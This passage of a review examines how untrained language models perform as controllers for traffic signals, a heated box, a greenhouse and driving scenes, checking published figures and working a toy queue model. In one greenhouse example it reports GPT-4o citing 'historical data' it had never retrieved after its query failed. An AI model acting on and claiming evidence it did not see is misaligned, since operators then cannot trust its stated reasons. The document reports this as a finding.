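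where AQL is the network's average queue and AWT the average wait. In the Jinan 1 column, MaxPressure has a queue of 72.67 and a wait of 59.93 seconds, so $N$ is 4,365. That is the number of vehicles in Jinan 2. Advanced-CoLight has 105.61 and 60.40 in the same column, which gives 6,295, the correct number for Jinan 1. The language models' rows follow MaxPressure's. A comparison between a language model and a reinforcement learning controller in either column therefore sets results from different traffic side by side. The table of repeated runs has the same problem on Jinan 1, and so do the significance tests based on it.

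Jinan 3 and the two Hangzhou data sets pass this check for the conventional controllers. They pass less well for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose figures on Jinan 3 imply 5,243 vehicles instead of 5,494. The gap is too small to suggest that the model was tested on a different data set, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few seconds between scores.

HeraldLight's table seems to have a smaller slip of the same kind. GPT-4's average queue is 133 on Jinan 2 and 106 on Jinan 3, while the other strong models have about 100 to 106 on Jinan 2 and 129 on Jinan 3. In LLMLight's results, ChatGPT-3.5's queue on Jinan 1 works out to 545 seconds of queuing per vehicle, longer than the whole reported trip. Lai and colleagues also report untrained Qwen2-7B's travel time on Hangzhou 1 as 622 seconds in one table and 789 in another.

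These slips are too small to explain the difference between 275 and 1,306 seconds, so the broad result holds, but they do mean that a one-second lead in these tables is no evidence of a better model. Even repeated runs by the same team can differ. Qwen3-32B took 300 seconds in ProcessLight's main Jinan 1 column but averaged 310 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of only 1.3.

### Why strong models finish close to a queue rule

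LLMLight prompts the model to prioritize long queues, which is nearly the same rule as MaxPressure. A model that follows this rule faithfully should therefore produce travel times similar to MaxPressure's, whatever its other abilities.

This would explain why models of very different ability perform about equally well. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and produces long reasoning before it answers, while OpenAI sold GPT-4o-mini as a small, cheap model. Yet in HeraldLight's table, their travel times on the Jinan and Hangzhou data sets never differ by more than about 4 seconds. Once a model can reliably find the largest of four numbers, greater ability would help little. Travel times can't prove this explanation, though. A direct test would count how often each model chooses the same phase as the rule.

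ProcessLight's prompt even names the phase with the highest pressure. A program that always chose that phase would behave roughly like MaxPressure and take about 298 seconds on Jinan 3. Qwen2.5-3B took 327 seconds, so it must have sometimes chosen other phases, and on balance those choices made traffic worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro must also have chosen other phases, but it took 13 seconds less than MaxPressure. The prompt also contains waiting times, recent trends and the state of neighbouring junctions, none of which MaxPressure uses, so the improvement may come from better information, better judgement, or both. A rule that used the same information would be a fairer comparison.

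Advanced-CoLight is one such opponent, because it exchanges information between junctions. In the three data sets without swapped columns, its times were 286, 329 and 408 seconds, against 285, 322 and 412 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An untrained model from 2026 therefore matched one of the stronger reinforcement learning controllers when that controller also had to work on streets it had not trained on. In LLMLight's tests, Advanced-CoLight could train on traffic from the test cities, and it beat GPT-4 on all five data sets by 1 to 14 seconds.

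The small set of actions also limits every controller. DynamicLight, a conventional learning method, chooses how long each green lasts as well as which phase gets it. In HeraldLight's table, trips on Jinan 1 averaged 239 seconds under DynamicLight and 275 under the best untrained model. HeraldLight, which also sets the duration, averaged 235 after training. Choosing the duration seems to save 35 to 40 seconds per trip, many times the difference between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. An untrained model that could set the duration might save some of that time too, but it could also choose the duration badly.

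Ordinary traffic offers little opportunity to use a language model's general knowledge, so Zou and colleagues collected 200 written descriptions of incidents, such as accidents and the end of the school day, along with the action traffic managers took in each. Random choice matched the managers in 25% of cases. LALight, which uses a 72-billion-parameter language model, matched them in 82%, while LLMLight, with a model fine-tuned for ordinary signal control, matched them in only 42%. MaxPressure cannot process written descriptions, so this test does not apply to it. In another test, 5% of the vehicles in Hangzhou 1 were emergency vehicles. Their average travel time was 288 seconds under MaxPressure and 234 seconds under LALight.

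### How a controller can do worse than chance

A controller with no knowledge of traffic should do about as well as the random policy. A controller that does much worse must be choosing the wrong phase more often than chance would. A toy junction with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose three cars join the queue for each of the four phases in every 35-second slot, and one green clears up to 15 cars. Twelve cars arrive per slot, so the junction has spare capacity. If the controller always serves the longest queue, it ends up serving the phases in rotation. Each green then clears a queue of 12 cars and leaves 18 cars in the other three queues.

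A controller that picks at random gives each phase a green in one slot out of four on average. Each phase can then clear an average of 15 / 4 = 3.75 cars per slot, more than the three that arrive, so queues do not keep growing. They are longer and less regular, however, because some greens are wasted on short queues and some phases wait a long time. In the long run, the queues average about 95 cars in total.

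Now suppose the controller always serves the shortest queue. In the first slot all four queues are equal, so it picks one and empties it. In the next slot that queue has only three new cars, fewer than any other, so it gets the green again, and the same happens in every later slot. The other three queues each gain three cars per slot and lose none, so the total grows by nine cars per slot, or about 925 in an hour.

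This controller performs worse than a random policy because it is perfectly consistent. The random policy does not account for queue length, but it eventually returns to every queue.

Real models are rarely wrong every time, so consider a controller that serves the shortest queue in a share $q$ of slots, picked at random, and the longest queue in the rest. When the queues are long, the inverted choices all go to the same nearly empty phase. The other three phases share the remaining greens, which clear up to $15(1-q)$ cars per slot, while nine cars arrive. Their queues grow without limit when

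$$15(1-q) < 9, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > 0.4.$$

When the error rate is below 40%, the junction keeps up with traffic, though queues lengthen as the rate rises. At 50%, the number of waiting cars grows by 1.5 per slot, or about 150 in an hour. A small increase in the error rate can therefore make a controller that looks mediocre jam the road.

Uneven traffic makes the limits tighter. The next table repeats the calculation with the same 12 cars per slot, but six arrive for one phase and two for each of the others.

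| | Three cars per phase | Six, two, two and two |
|---|---|---|
| Always longest queue | stable | stable |
| Always random | stable | grows by about 230 cars an hour |
| Always shortest queue | grows by about 925 cars an hour | grows by about 1,030 cars an hour |
| Share of random choices tolerated | 100% | 80% |
| Share of shortest-queue choices tolerated | 40% | 33% |

In the uneven case, even the random policy fails, because the busy phase needs more than the quarter of green slots that random choice gives it. This is one plausible reason the random policy does so badly in the published tests. A controller that usually serves the longest queue can make random choices in up to 80% of slots before it loses control, but inverted choices in only a third of slots.

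The toy example lets queues grow without limit, but a real road fills up and blocks the junction behind it, so a network could fail sooner than the calculation for one junction suggests. The example also assumes a constant error rate. If a language model makes more mistakes when the numbers are large, its errors would become more common as the queues grew.

### Occasional and systematic errors

The published waiting times suggest that the worst models had a systematic bias. Vehicles on Jinan 1 waited an average of 953 seconds, or 27 slots, at a junction under Qwen2-0.5B, compared with 99 seconds under the random policy. A phase with a one-in-four chance of getting the green in each slot has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of going 27 slots in a row without it. Full roads and queues too long for one green must account for some of the wait, but an average this long is hard to explain unless some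 streams of traffic got almost no green light.

ChatGPT-3.5 shows a milder form of the same pattern. On Jinan 1, its travel time was 10% shorter than the random policy's, but its average wait was more than 50% longer. This can happen when a controller serves busy through lanes fairly well but neglects other lanes for long periods.

The test settings make repeated errors more likely. Lai and colleagues set the randomness of the output to zero for OpenAI's models and close to zero for the open ones. A model that gives a wrong answer for one kind of traffic will therefore tend to repeat it whenever that traffic recurs. Because one model runs all 12 junctions, the error can also appear at several of them at once. Human operators or a mix of different controllers would be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere.

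More randomness would not solve this, since it causes other problems. Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OracleTSC* that an uncertain model can give very different explanations for the same traffic state and choose different phases as a result. They call this reasoning drift and found that longer or more detailed reasoning did not fix it. Their training method rewards consistent answers and also changes how the model learns from traffic. It cut travel time under Llama3-8B by 75% on a standard benchmark, so trips took about four times as long under the untrained model.

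Jacob and colleagues argue that drift lets errors accumulate over time. In the toy junction, scattered errors accumulate only if random choices take too many greens away from a busy phase. Otherwise, the neglected queue grows until it is clearly the longest, and the next sensible decision clears it. Drift may therefore do most harm where one approach is much busier than the rest. Training could have reduced both inconsistency and steady bias, so Jacob and colleagues' results don't show how much each contributed to the fourfold difference.

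An error rate alone is a poor guide to the outcome, because the effect of errors also depends on where and when they occur. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* reports 558 faulty interactions out of 6,048, or about 9%. If these were scattered over all phases and junctions, they would delay drivers by a few seconds. But if most of them occurred when one left-turn lane was busy, drivers in that lane could wait for a very long time with little effect on the average wait across the network.

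*SIGMA* (2026) simulated a signal controller that takes priorities from a language model but can also run without them. The researchers made the model fail at random with a set probability, and whenever it failed, the controller fell back on its simpler configuration. Performance declined gradually as failures became more common.

That is good news for systems with a fallback, but the design of the test nearly guarantees it. Each failure lasts for a whole simulation run, so the average result is simply a mixture of good runs and fallback runs,

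$$(1-p)\,J_{\text{full}} + p\,J_{\text{fallback}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of failure and each $J$ is a performance score. Errors have no chance to build up within a run. The system also knows that the model has failed, whereas a confident answer in favour of the wrong phase would pass straight through to the lights.

### Answers that the program cannot read

A model that reasons well can cause the same traffic jam as one with an inverted goal if the program can't find a valid phase in its answer. The program still has to show some signal for the next 30 seconds, and if it always uses the same default phase, that phase gets the green after every unreadable answer, just as the shortest queue gets it after every wrong answer in the toy example. With equal traffic on all phases, the limit on unreadable answers is again 40%. When every answer is unreadable, the other three queues again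 grow by nine cars per slot.

Lai and colleagues do not say what LLMLight does when it cannot read a model's answer, but the description of their public code lists a folder of error logs for the ChatGPT agents, so some answers evidently caused trouble. If LLMLight switches to a default phase in these cases, that could account for part of the very poor scores of the smallest models, which are also the most likely to get the format wrong. Without a count of unreadable answers, we cannot tell how much of the poor performance comes from reasoning and how much from formatting. The score still correctly describes the controller as a whole, because drivers would be stuck at the same red light with either kind of error.

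HeraldLight parses the signal phase and its duration from the model's answer. The published algorithm carries out actions first and then marks any that fail as hallucinations, so that a second model can correct them for use in training. No step in the algorithm replaces a failed action before the lights change.

By contrast, *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* specifies its fallback. A program checks each answer against a fixed template for the action, the duration and several other entries. If the answer doesn't fit, the system discards it and uses the phase that a conventional neural network has already proposed. The system then loses only whatever the language model might have added. In the toy junction, a fallback to the longest queue would make the controller safe however often its answers were unreadable.

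Researchers could settle much of this by also reporting, for each model, the share of answers the program rejected and the share of greens each phase received. A model that gave 90% of its greens to one phase would then be easy to spot.

### Conditions that the simulations leave out

All the scores above for untrained models come from one-hour simulations. Lai and colleagues also ran a 24-hour test and two tests with about four times the normal traffic, but they used a fine-tuned model. It is unknown how an untrained model would handle a night of nearly empty roads followed by a rush hour. Its prompt doesn't include earlier decisions, so its performance shouldn't degrade over a longer run, but rare traffic patterns would have more chances to occur.

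The simulator also pauses while a model writes its answer. Lai and colleagues found that GPT-4 took 8.6 seconds for one junction and 13 seconds for 20 junctions at once, or about 25% to 37% of a 35-second slot and 43% to 65% of a 20-second one.

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, measured how differences between simulation and reality affect reinforcement learning controllers. They trained each controller in one simulated environment, then moved it to another that stood in for the real world. The second environment had noisy or broken detectors, delayed signals, different driving behaviour or restrictions on which phase may follow which. Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse. Delays, which lasted 20 to 60 seconds with decisions made every 10 seconds, did the most damage.

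Al Rafi and colleagues did not test language models, which might be more robust because they have not adapted to one simulator. They might also be more fragile, because they take longer to answer and rely on text counts that don't show whether a detector is broken. If a detector always reported zero, its lane would look empty, and a model following the queue rule would neglect that lane even though its reasoning contained no errors.

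Zou and colleagues report that their system manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day on real streets and shortened average queues by about 5%. However, the system uses their own model, which they trained on expert decisions and simulated traffic.

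## What happens when a language model controls temperature?

At a traffic junction, a language model picks one of four signal phases, and the prompt almost gives away the right one. To heat a room, the model must instead choose a number for how strongly to heat, and any excess heat lingers after the heater goes off. In July 2026, Østensen and colleagues published a test of five general models on a task of this kind, without training any of them for it.

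### A box with a heater and a fan

The model must keep a simulated box of 50 × 50 × 60 centimetres at a target temperature that changes over about 360 minutes. Once a minute, it receives the target and the air temperatures inside and outside the box. It responds with a short explanation, a heater level between 0 and 1, and whether the fan should be on or off. If the response is invalid, a program prompts the model again.

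The prompt again includes part of the solution. It states that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it, and it recommends small settings for small deviations. It doesn't give the strength of either device, so the model has to find a suitable level as it goes.

A heat-balance equation describes how the box behaves:

$$\rho C_p V\,\frac{dT}{dt} = H - \rho C_p F\,(T - T_{amb})$$

The left side is the rate at which the air in the box gains heat. It equals the heat needed to warm all the air by one degree, $\rho C_p V$, times the rate at which the temperature $T$ changes, where $\rho$ is the air's density, $C_p$ is its specific heat and $V$ is its volume. On the right, $H$ is the heater's power, and the last term is the cooling from the fan, which exchanges air at a rate $F$ with surroundings at temperature $T_{amb}$. The fan removes more heat the warmer the box is than its surroundings,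 and none when the two temperatures are equal.

The equation treats the air as perfectly mixed. It also leaves out heat loss through the walls, so the simulated box never cools while the fan is off.

Østensen and colleagues estimated the strength of the heater and the fan from measurements. The simulator logs that they print fit a simple approximation for the change in one minute:

$$\Delta T \approx 0.26\,u_h - 0.038\,u_f\,(T - T_{amb})$$

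Here $u_h$ is the heater level, and $u_f$ is 1 when the fan is on and 0 when it is off. A minute of full heating adds about a quarter of a degree. At 27 °C, with the surroundings at 20 °C, the fan removes about the same amount.

### How closely the models followed the target

Four of the five models are open and fairly small: Gemma-3 1B, Phi-4 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-3 14B. The fifth is GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model from 2024. Each model controlled the box under three prompts: one with no limit on the equipment, one with an instruction to heat as little as possible, and one with an instruction to use the fan as little as possible. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average distance from the target), or a description where the study's text has no figure.

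| Model | No limit | Save the heater | Save the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.086 °C | 0.098 °C | 0.104 °C |
| GPT-4o | below 1 °C | below 0.2 °C | clearly worse |
| Mistral 7B | below 1 °C | 6.5 °C | poor, temperature kept rising |
| Phi-4 Mini | mostly several degrees too cold | poor | improved |
| Gemma-3 1B | mostly several degrees too cold | improved, still poor | poor |

Qwen-3's error with no limit is about a third of what the heater can add in one minute, so it had little room to improve. But the task is easy for conventional code, which can calculate the right heater level with one division if it has the two constants in the approximation above. Østensen and colleagues compared the language models only with each other, so it is unknown whether Qwen-3 would beat an ordinary thermostat.

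The models also differed in how they used the equipment. With no limit, Mristral ran 15 to 20 minutes behind the target and heated in short, strong bursts. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o adjusted the heat gradually. GPT-4o was smoother, but Qwen-3 stayed closer to the target and used the heater and fan less. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini left the fan on and the heater very low while the box was far too cold. A traffic-signal controller that keeps choosing the wrong phase has the same kind of steady bias, which jams the junction.

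### When the prompt asks for less heating

In the second run, the prompt ranked minimizing heater use above matching the target. Followed literally, this would mean no heating at all. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o treated it as a preference, heating less but staying within 0.2 °C of the target on average. Mistral almost stopped heating. At minute 30 the target was nearly 7 °C above the surroundings, so Mistral's average error of 6.5 °C is about what a box with no heater would produce.

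Mistral was partly following the prompt. But it also ran the fan while the box was too cold, which neither priority calls for, and this wasted heat.

Østensen and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to warm the box with the fan. They note that short bursts might spread the heater's warmth around a real box, although long ones cool it. However, the explanations they print from Mistral suggest a different mistake. In two examples, Mistral correctly described the fan as cooling the box but used it when the box needed warming. At minute 30, with the box at 23.9 °C and a target of 26.8 °C, it turned the heater off and wrote that it would "turn on the fan to reduce the temperature". In the other example, with the box at 25 °C and a target of 30 °C, it started the fan "to cool down the enclosure". Of the five models, only Gemma-3 wrote in the printed examples that the fan would raise the temperature.

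The prompt already explained the fan correctly, so explaining it again would probably not have helped Mistral, but adding a line stating that the box is three degrees too cold and must get warmer might have helped.

By contrast, Gemma-3 got closer to the target when the prompt asked it to save the heater, because it did not follow the request and heated more than before. It also heated more than any other model in that run. Someone who looked only at the temperature curve might think Gemma-3 had handled the extra instruction well.

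Phi-4 Mini improved in the run that penalised fan use. It almost stopped using the fan and relied on the heater, which made the problem simpler. Østensen and colleagues don't take the improvement as a sign that it understood the box better.

### Grading the explanations

Østensen and colleagues also judged the explanations on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Their findings |
|---|---|---|
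| Robustness to misinterpretation | Does the model know what the heater and the fan do? | Gemma-3 was consistently wrong, Phi-4 Mini sometimes |
| Coherence | Does the action match the explanation? | always for Qwen-3 and GPT-4o, occasionally for Mistral, rarely for the smaller two |
| Depth | Does the explanation go beyond "too cold, so heat"? | Qwen-3 most often, then GPT-4o |
| Cohesiveness | Does it combine the equipment, the deviation and the goal into one physical account? | Qwen-3 and GPT-4o did |
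| Temporal reasoning | Does it consider how earlier and present settings affect later temperatures? | GPT-4o most often, then Qwen-3 |

Gemma-3, among the worst performers, made basic errors. It wrote several times in its explanations that the fan was "already at 20C", apparently confusing the fan's setting with the surrounding temperature.

Østensen and colleagues conclude that better explanations correlated strongly with better control. This holds when comparing the smallest models with the largest, but not among the top models. GPT-4o gave the most forward-looking explanations, which the researchers compare to a rudimentary form of model predictive control, a conventional method that chooses actions by predicting their effects. Yet Qwen-3 followed the target more closely in all three runs. Gemma-3 also achieved a better result under the heater penalty without giving better explanations.

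One printed example suggests why GPT-4o did worse than one would expect from its explanations. The box was at 25 °C, the target and the surroundings were both at 20 °C, and the prompt asked for minimal fan use. GPT-4o left everything off because it expected the box to cool naturally towards its surroundings. That would have been right for a real box with leaky walls, but the simulated box would have stayed at 25 °C, which the prompt didn't mention. The same expectation would explain why GPT-4o was slow to bring the temperature down after each peak when it had to minimise fan use.

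The printed examples also cast doubt on GPT-4o's perfect mark for coherence. At minute 30 of the fan-saving run, it wrote that it could slightly reduce the heater from its previous level of 0.40, and then set it to 0.50, although the box was already 0.1 °C too warm. In another case it wrote that it would cut the heater to zero and kept it at 0.50. Østensen and colleagues give frequencies in words such as "occasionally" and publish no counts, so two contradictions can't show how common the problem is. They do show that "always" is too strong. (Coherence is also a limited test, since an explanation can match an action without having produced it.)

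A model's single decisions, like its explanations, can be a misleading guide to how well it controls temperature. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, simulated a room in which an expert rule prescribes one of five levels of heating or cooling at each step. They counted how often a model chose the prescribed level, with a second program giving hints after a wrong choice. Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 39.5% of steps. In a separate test, GPT-4o reached 93% and DeepSeek-V3 98%, but the temperature under GPT-4o often fluctuated irregularly or approached the target slowly.

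By contrast, a small model that Wang and colleagues had trained for the task kept the temperature in the target range 95% of the time after they renamed the heating levels, even though it agreed with the rule in only 74% of steps. As at a junction, the damage depends on when errors occur and whether they repeat, as well as how many there are.

### A forecast before each action

Østensen and colleagues then gave Qwen-3 and GPT-4o a simulation tool. Each model submits a plan of ten actions, one per minute, and the tool returns the predicted temperatures, the final error and a cost. The model can revise and resubmit its plan up to a fixed number of times before committing to one.

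With the tool, Qwen-3's temperature curve was smoother and overshot less. The fan ran intermittently rather than for long periods, and the heater ran at a much lower level. The researchers compared the curves but reported no error figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Their examples do show what the tool corrects. In one, the target temperature rises by just under 0.1 °C a minute and reaches 26.7 °C after ten minutes. Without the tool, Qwen-3 planned to start the heater at 0.82 and raise it to full power with the fan off, and wrote that this would avoid overshooting. By the approximation above, the plan would have added about 2.3 °C and left the box 1.5 °C too warm. In a similar situation with the tool, Qwen-3's first simulated plan ended 1.16 °C too warm. It then tried a plan that ran the fan for three minutes in the middle and ended 0.41 °C too warm.

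That plan is better, but still poor. It keeps turning the heater up while using the fan to remove some of the heat. Holding the heater at about 0.37 with the fan off would have followed the target almost exactly. The model can use the tool to detect a bad plan, but it still has to generate a good one.

GPT-4o searched in a similar way. Its target rose by less than 0.2 °C and then stayed level. The first plan kept the fan off and the heater mostly at half power, and ended 1.06 °C too warm. The second kept the fan on and ended 1.55 °C too cold. The plan it settled on mixed the two and ended 0.34 °C too warm. About three minutes of gentle heating, with the heater and fan then left off, would have been nearly perfect. GPT-4o kept the heater at 0.40 to the end, as if the box were losing heat.

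These forecasts were probably also better than any a real controller would get. The study describes only one model of the box, so the tool and the simulated box seem to use the same equation, which would make the tool's forecasts exact.

### The same task on a real box

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) tested GPT-4o on a physical greenhouse of the same dimensions, with a live plant inside. One version of the controller had only a prompt with the current, surrounding and target temperatures. Another could look up data from earlier runs. The others could try out settings on a predictor, which was either a linear model, a neural network with a memory of recent readings (an LSTM), or a hybrid of the heat-balance equation and a neural network that corrects it.

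GPT-4o followed the target temperature reasonably well with the prompt alone. The versions with past data and with the LSTM had the lowest errors, but the prompt-only version came close when its prompt also asked it to limit fan use. The versions with linear and hybrid predictors had middling results. Adding past data or a predictor changed how GPT-4o used the heater but did not always reduce the error.

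Adding a predictor also made the controller more sensitive to instructions. When the prompt asked for less fan use, the prompt-only version hardly changed, because it already used the fan sparingly. The versions with a predictor cut fan use sharply and then strayed further from the target temperature whenever the target fell, since the fan is the main way to cool the greenhouse.

The published examples suggest three ways in which help can fail. First, the model can misuse a good forecast. In one case, the greenhouse was at 27 °C and the target was 30 °C. The LSTM predicted 28.93 °C with the heater at 0.8 and 30.08 °C at full power. GPT-4o chose 0.8, and the summary of its evidence lists that setting as the closest to 30 °C, although full power was about 1 °C closer. The stated reason was to avoid overshooting, but the predicted overshoot at full power was only 0.08 °C.

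The forecast can also be wrong. Given the same temperatures, the hybrid predicted 28.97 °C at full power, more than a degree below the LSTM's prediction. With everything off in a room at 23 °C, the LSTM predicted slight cooling and the hybrid predicted slight warming.

In the third example, GPT-4o was supposed to consult an earlier run before warming the greenhouse from 28.4 °C to 31 °C, but the query for the temperature data failed. GPT-4o set the heater to 0.75, turned on the fan, which works against the heating, and cited "historical data" that it had not seen. Rasheed and colleagues noticed this because they logged the queries beside the explanation. They suggest that a controller should check that it has retrieved some data before it acts.

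In a companion paper, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) tested GPT-4o against conventional methods on this greenhouse. Model predictive control had the lowest error, reinforcement learning did moderately well, and results varied widely between versions of GPT-4o. They declined to name a winner because the temperature sensor was only accurate to within 0.5 °C. Qwen-3's lead over GPT-4o in the heater-saving simulation was at most about 0.1 °C, too small for such a sensor to detect reliably.

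The companion paper also gives a reason to be careful with the simulated results. Of four methods for predicting the real greenhouse's temperature, the heat-balance equation alone was the worst. At the heater's rated 100 watts, the equation predicts that the air would warm by about 33 °C a minute, more than a hundred times faster than in Østensen and colleagues' logs. They attribute the need to adjust the heater's strength to the uneven temperature inside the box. Presumably the walls and equipment also absorb much of the heat and release it later. A controller for the real box has to deal with those delays, which the simulation leaves out.

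### Newer models and larger buildings

A small box whose temperature changes by a quarter of a degree a minute is an easy test, because the model has a full minute to answer and one bad setting does little harm. Østensen and colleagues also report a single error figure for each run and did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary. All five models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

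*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT Sol-6, on a harder task. The model set the heating and cooling targets for five zones of a simulated office every 15 minutes. Its prompt included the last ten steps of the building's history and a description of how the zones and equipment connect. In all six test weeks, which covered different climates and seasons, this controller ranked first on a score that weighted energy use and comfort equally. It beat competitors including a fixed schedule, a reinforcement learning controller and a planner with a learned model of the building. In all three summer weeks, the fixed schedule kept people comfortable slightly more often but used more energy.

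Bhatt and colleagues also ran one summer week five times with their own controller and with DARLIN, an earlier design that adds summaries of research papers to the prompt. Both used the same model with its randomness set to zero. Their controller used 305 kWh on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. DARLIN averaged 335 kWh with a standard deviation of 36, so a single run could have made it look about as good as the other controller or far worse. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this variation to the summaries, which a language model rewrote at every step. Østensen and colleagues' prompt is much more uniform, but their runs don't show whether its results are equally steady.

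Evidence from occupied buildings is scarce. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and judged none of the systems ready for routine use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 relied on simulation alone. Two of the other three came from the same project in a real office, where a language model adjusted the temperature settings with people still involved in the decisions. The project reported energy savings of 47.9% over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks.

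## How do reasoning errors appear in driving and robot control?

Driving and robot control are harder in three ways than controlling traffic signals at a junction or the temperature in a heated box. In those simpler tasks, sensors supply numbers, the model chooses one of four signal phases or a couple of settings, and the next decision can correct most mistakes.

Cars and robots usually sense the world through cameras, so the model must infer from an image what LLMLight's prompt provides as text, such as how many cars are waiting in a lane. A wrong action can therefore start with a perception error, in which the model misreads the scene, or a reasoning error, in which it draws a wrong conclusion from a scene it has read correctly. The actions are also continuous, so two answers can both have a car slow down, but by different amounts.

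Driving and robot control also leave less time for each decision. In a driving simulation described below, each car needed a new decision every half second, but the reported computing time works out to roughly 8 to 12 seconds per decision. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, attributes such delays in robot control to slow model reasoning and limited internet speeds. Errors can also be harder to correct, because a later decision can't undo a collision the way the next green light can release a neglected queue.

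### From the key object to the driving decision

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models get from perception to a decision. It contains 6,650 multiple-choice questions about 1,295 photographs from forward-facing car cameras. The questions follow six steps. In one example, the most important object is a traffic light, the light is green, it is daytime, traffic is heavy, the best action is to drive straight on, and speeding up would carry a moderate risk.

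The table gives the scores, in percent, of four models that accept images as well as text. None saw worked examples.

| Level | Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Which object matters most? | 67 | 63 | 68 | 66 |
| Object | What state is it in? | 74 | 74 | 68 | 59 |
| Scene | What are the weather and light? | 93 | 77 | 77 | 65 |
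| Scene | Are there special factors, such as roadworks? | 46 | 26 | 38 | 34 |
| Decision | What is the best action? | 57 | 49 | 55 | 41 |
| Decision | How risky is a given action? | 52 | 55 | 38 | 35 |

The special factors step was the hardest, partly because the scoring is strict. A model may select several options, and a single wrong one brings the score to zero. The risk question has three options in the published template, so the two Qwen models barely beat random guessing.

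Each question is separate, so a model does not build on its earlier answers. Tang and colleagues checked whether the steps are linked by calculating correlations between the Qwen models' scores on different tasks. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, so good perception did little to predict good decisions.

GPT-4.1 chose the best action more often in high-risk scenes (72%) than overall (57%). This may be weak evidence that it understands danger, because the annotators rated a scene as high-risk when the driver should act at once, for example by braking, and a model that tends to answer "slow down" would do well there. Some small models did worse in high-risk scenes, such as LLaVA 7B, which scored 21% there and 41% overall.

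Pairs of nearly identical photographs gave a better test of whether models use the details that matter. If a model picks the best action with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, it should get both photographs right with probability $p^2$. LLaVA 7B was right on 45% of single photographs, which predicts 20% of pairs, but it got no pair right. This would happen if the model gave the same answer to both photographs when the correct answers differed, for instance because only one showed a pedestrian. LLaVA 72B got 21% of pairs right, close to the predicted 23%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

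### Nine labels for faulty reasoning

The models had to write their reasoning before they answered, and Tang and colleagues sorted the errors in it into nine categories. Logical errors were the most common in the two Qwen models' reasoning, and omitted cues and hallucinations were also in the top three.

In a logical error, the model may have seen the scene correctly but drew a conclusion that violates traffic rules or cause and effect. An omitted cue is something the model overlooked or misjudged, such as a brake light, turn signal or pedestrian's gesture. A hallucination is an invented object, attribute or relation. Omissions and hallucinations are both perception errors under the definition above, so the ranking does not show whether perception or reasoning causes more problems overall.

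The less common labels cover misjudged distances, wrong priorities, failure in rare situations, reliance on text over image or the reverse, decisions based on too little of the scene, and instability near a decision boundary, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the action. Tang and colleagues found, for example, that models did not distinguish consistently between changing lanes and turning. A single answer cannot really show instability, because that requires comparing answers to similar inputs. The paired photographs show it more directly.

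The labels are also hard to apply. A model that Tang and colleagues trained to assign them matched the human labels exactly in 65% of test cases and missed them in 23%. GPT-4.1, without this training, matched them exactly in 48%.

Longer reasoning can introduce errors, as it did with InternVL 38B, which scored well below the trend for its model family. When asked about special factors, it wrote out more steps than the smaller models did. Those steps sorted the options into categories such as lighting and weather and included an invented rule that it had to choose one from each, even when none applied.

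Drive-P2D uses still images, and no car acts on the models' answers, so it cannot show whether a model would notice a mistake half a second later and correct it.

### Reading a junction from camera images

*OmniTraffic* applies the camera problem to traffic signals, using 3D copies of 12 real junctions and street footage from South Korea and Tianjin. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, took the same 3,204-question test as ten people with no background in traffic engineering. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

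| Task | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count vehicles, in total or in one lane | 77.2 | 93.3 |
| Identify the number and function of lanes | 70.2 | 86.9 |
| Find the view with an emergency vehicle or obstruction | 98.9 | 93.3 |
| Match a camera view to a view from above | 39.2 | 100.0 |
| Put frames in order or follow a queue over time | 56.4 | 94.1 |
| Find the phase with the longest queue, an obstruction or an emergency vehicle | 82.0 | 88.8 |
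| Choose the next phase | 65.2 | 55.0 |

The models could spot an ambulance but had trouble saying where things were relative to the junction. They averaged 27.5% on matching a camera view to a view from above, which is close to guessing. A controller with this weakness might count a queue correctly but assign it to the wrong approach to the junction.

The models' other main difficulty was reasoning across time. On simulated scenes, they averaged 77.6% on questions with several images from the same moment but 38.7% when the images came from different moments, so the number of images was not the main problem.

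The last row of the table needs careful interpretation because the question asks only for the "optimal" phase, while the researchers took the correct answer from a rule based on MaxPressure, after excluding any phase that an obstacle blocked. People could see which phase had the most traffic, yet they agreed with the rule in only 55% of cases. They were probably applying a different standard, so some answers marked wrong may have been sensible. The models' perception was less accurate, but they agreed with the rule more often, perhaps because they had learned about traffic control from their training text. The model scores on this task are consistent with a set of 46 questions, in which case the best and worst models would be only four answers apart.

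Agreement of 65% could be enough to run a junction or far too little, depending on the controller's other choices. In the toy junction with uneven traffic, a controller that served the longest queue in 65% of slots would keep up with traffic if it chose at random in the remaining slots, but would jam the road if it always chose the shortest queue in those slots.

Format errors also affected some scores. The researchers limited answers to 500 tokens, a few hundred words, which may have cut off longer reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave no usable answer to 16% of the simulated questions and 33% of the real-world ones after three attempts.

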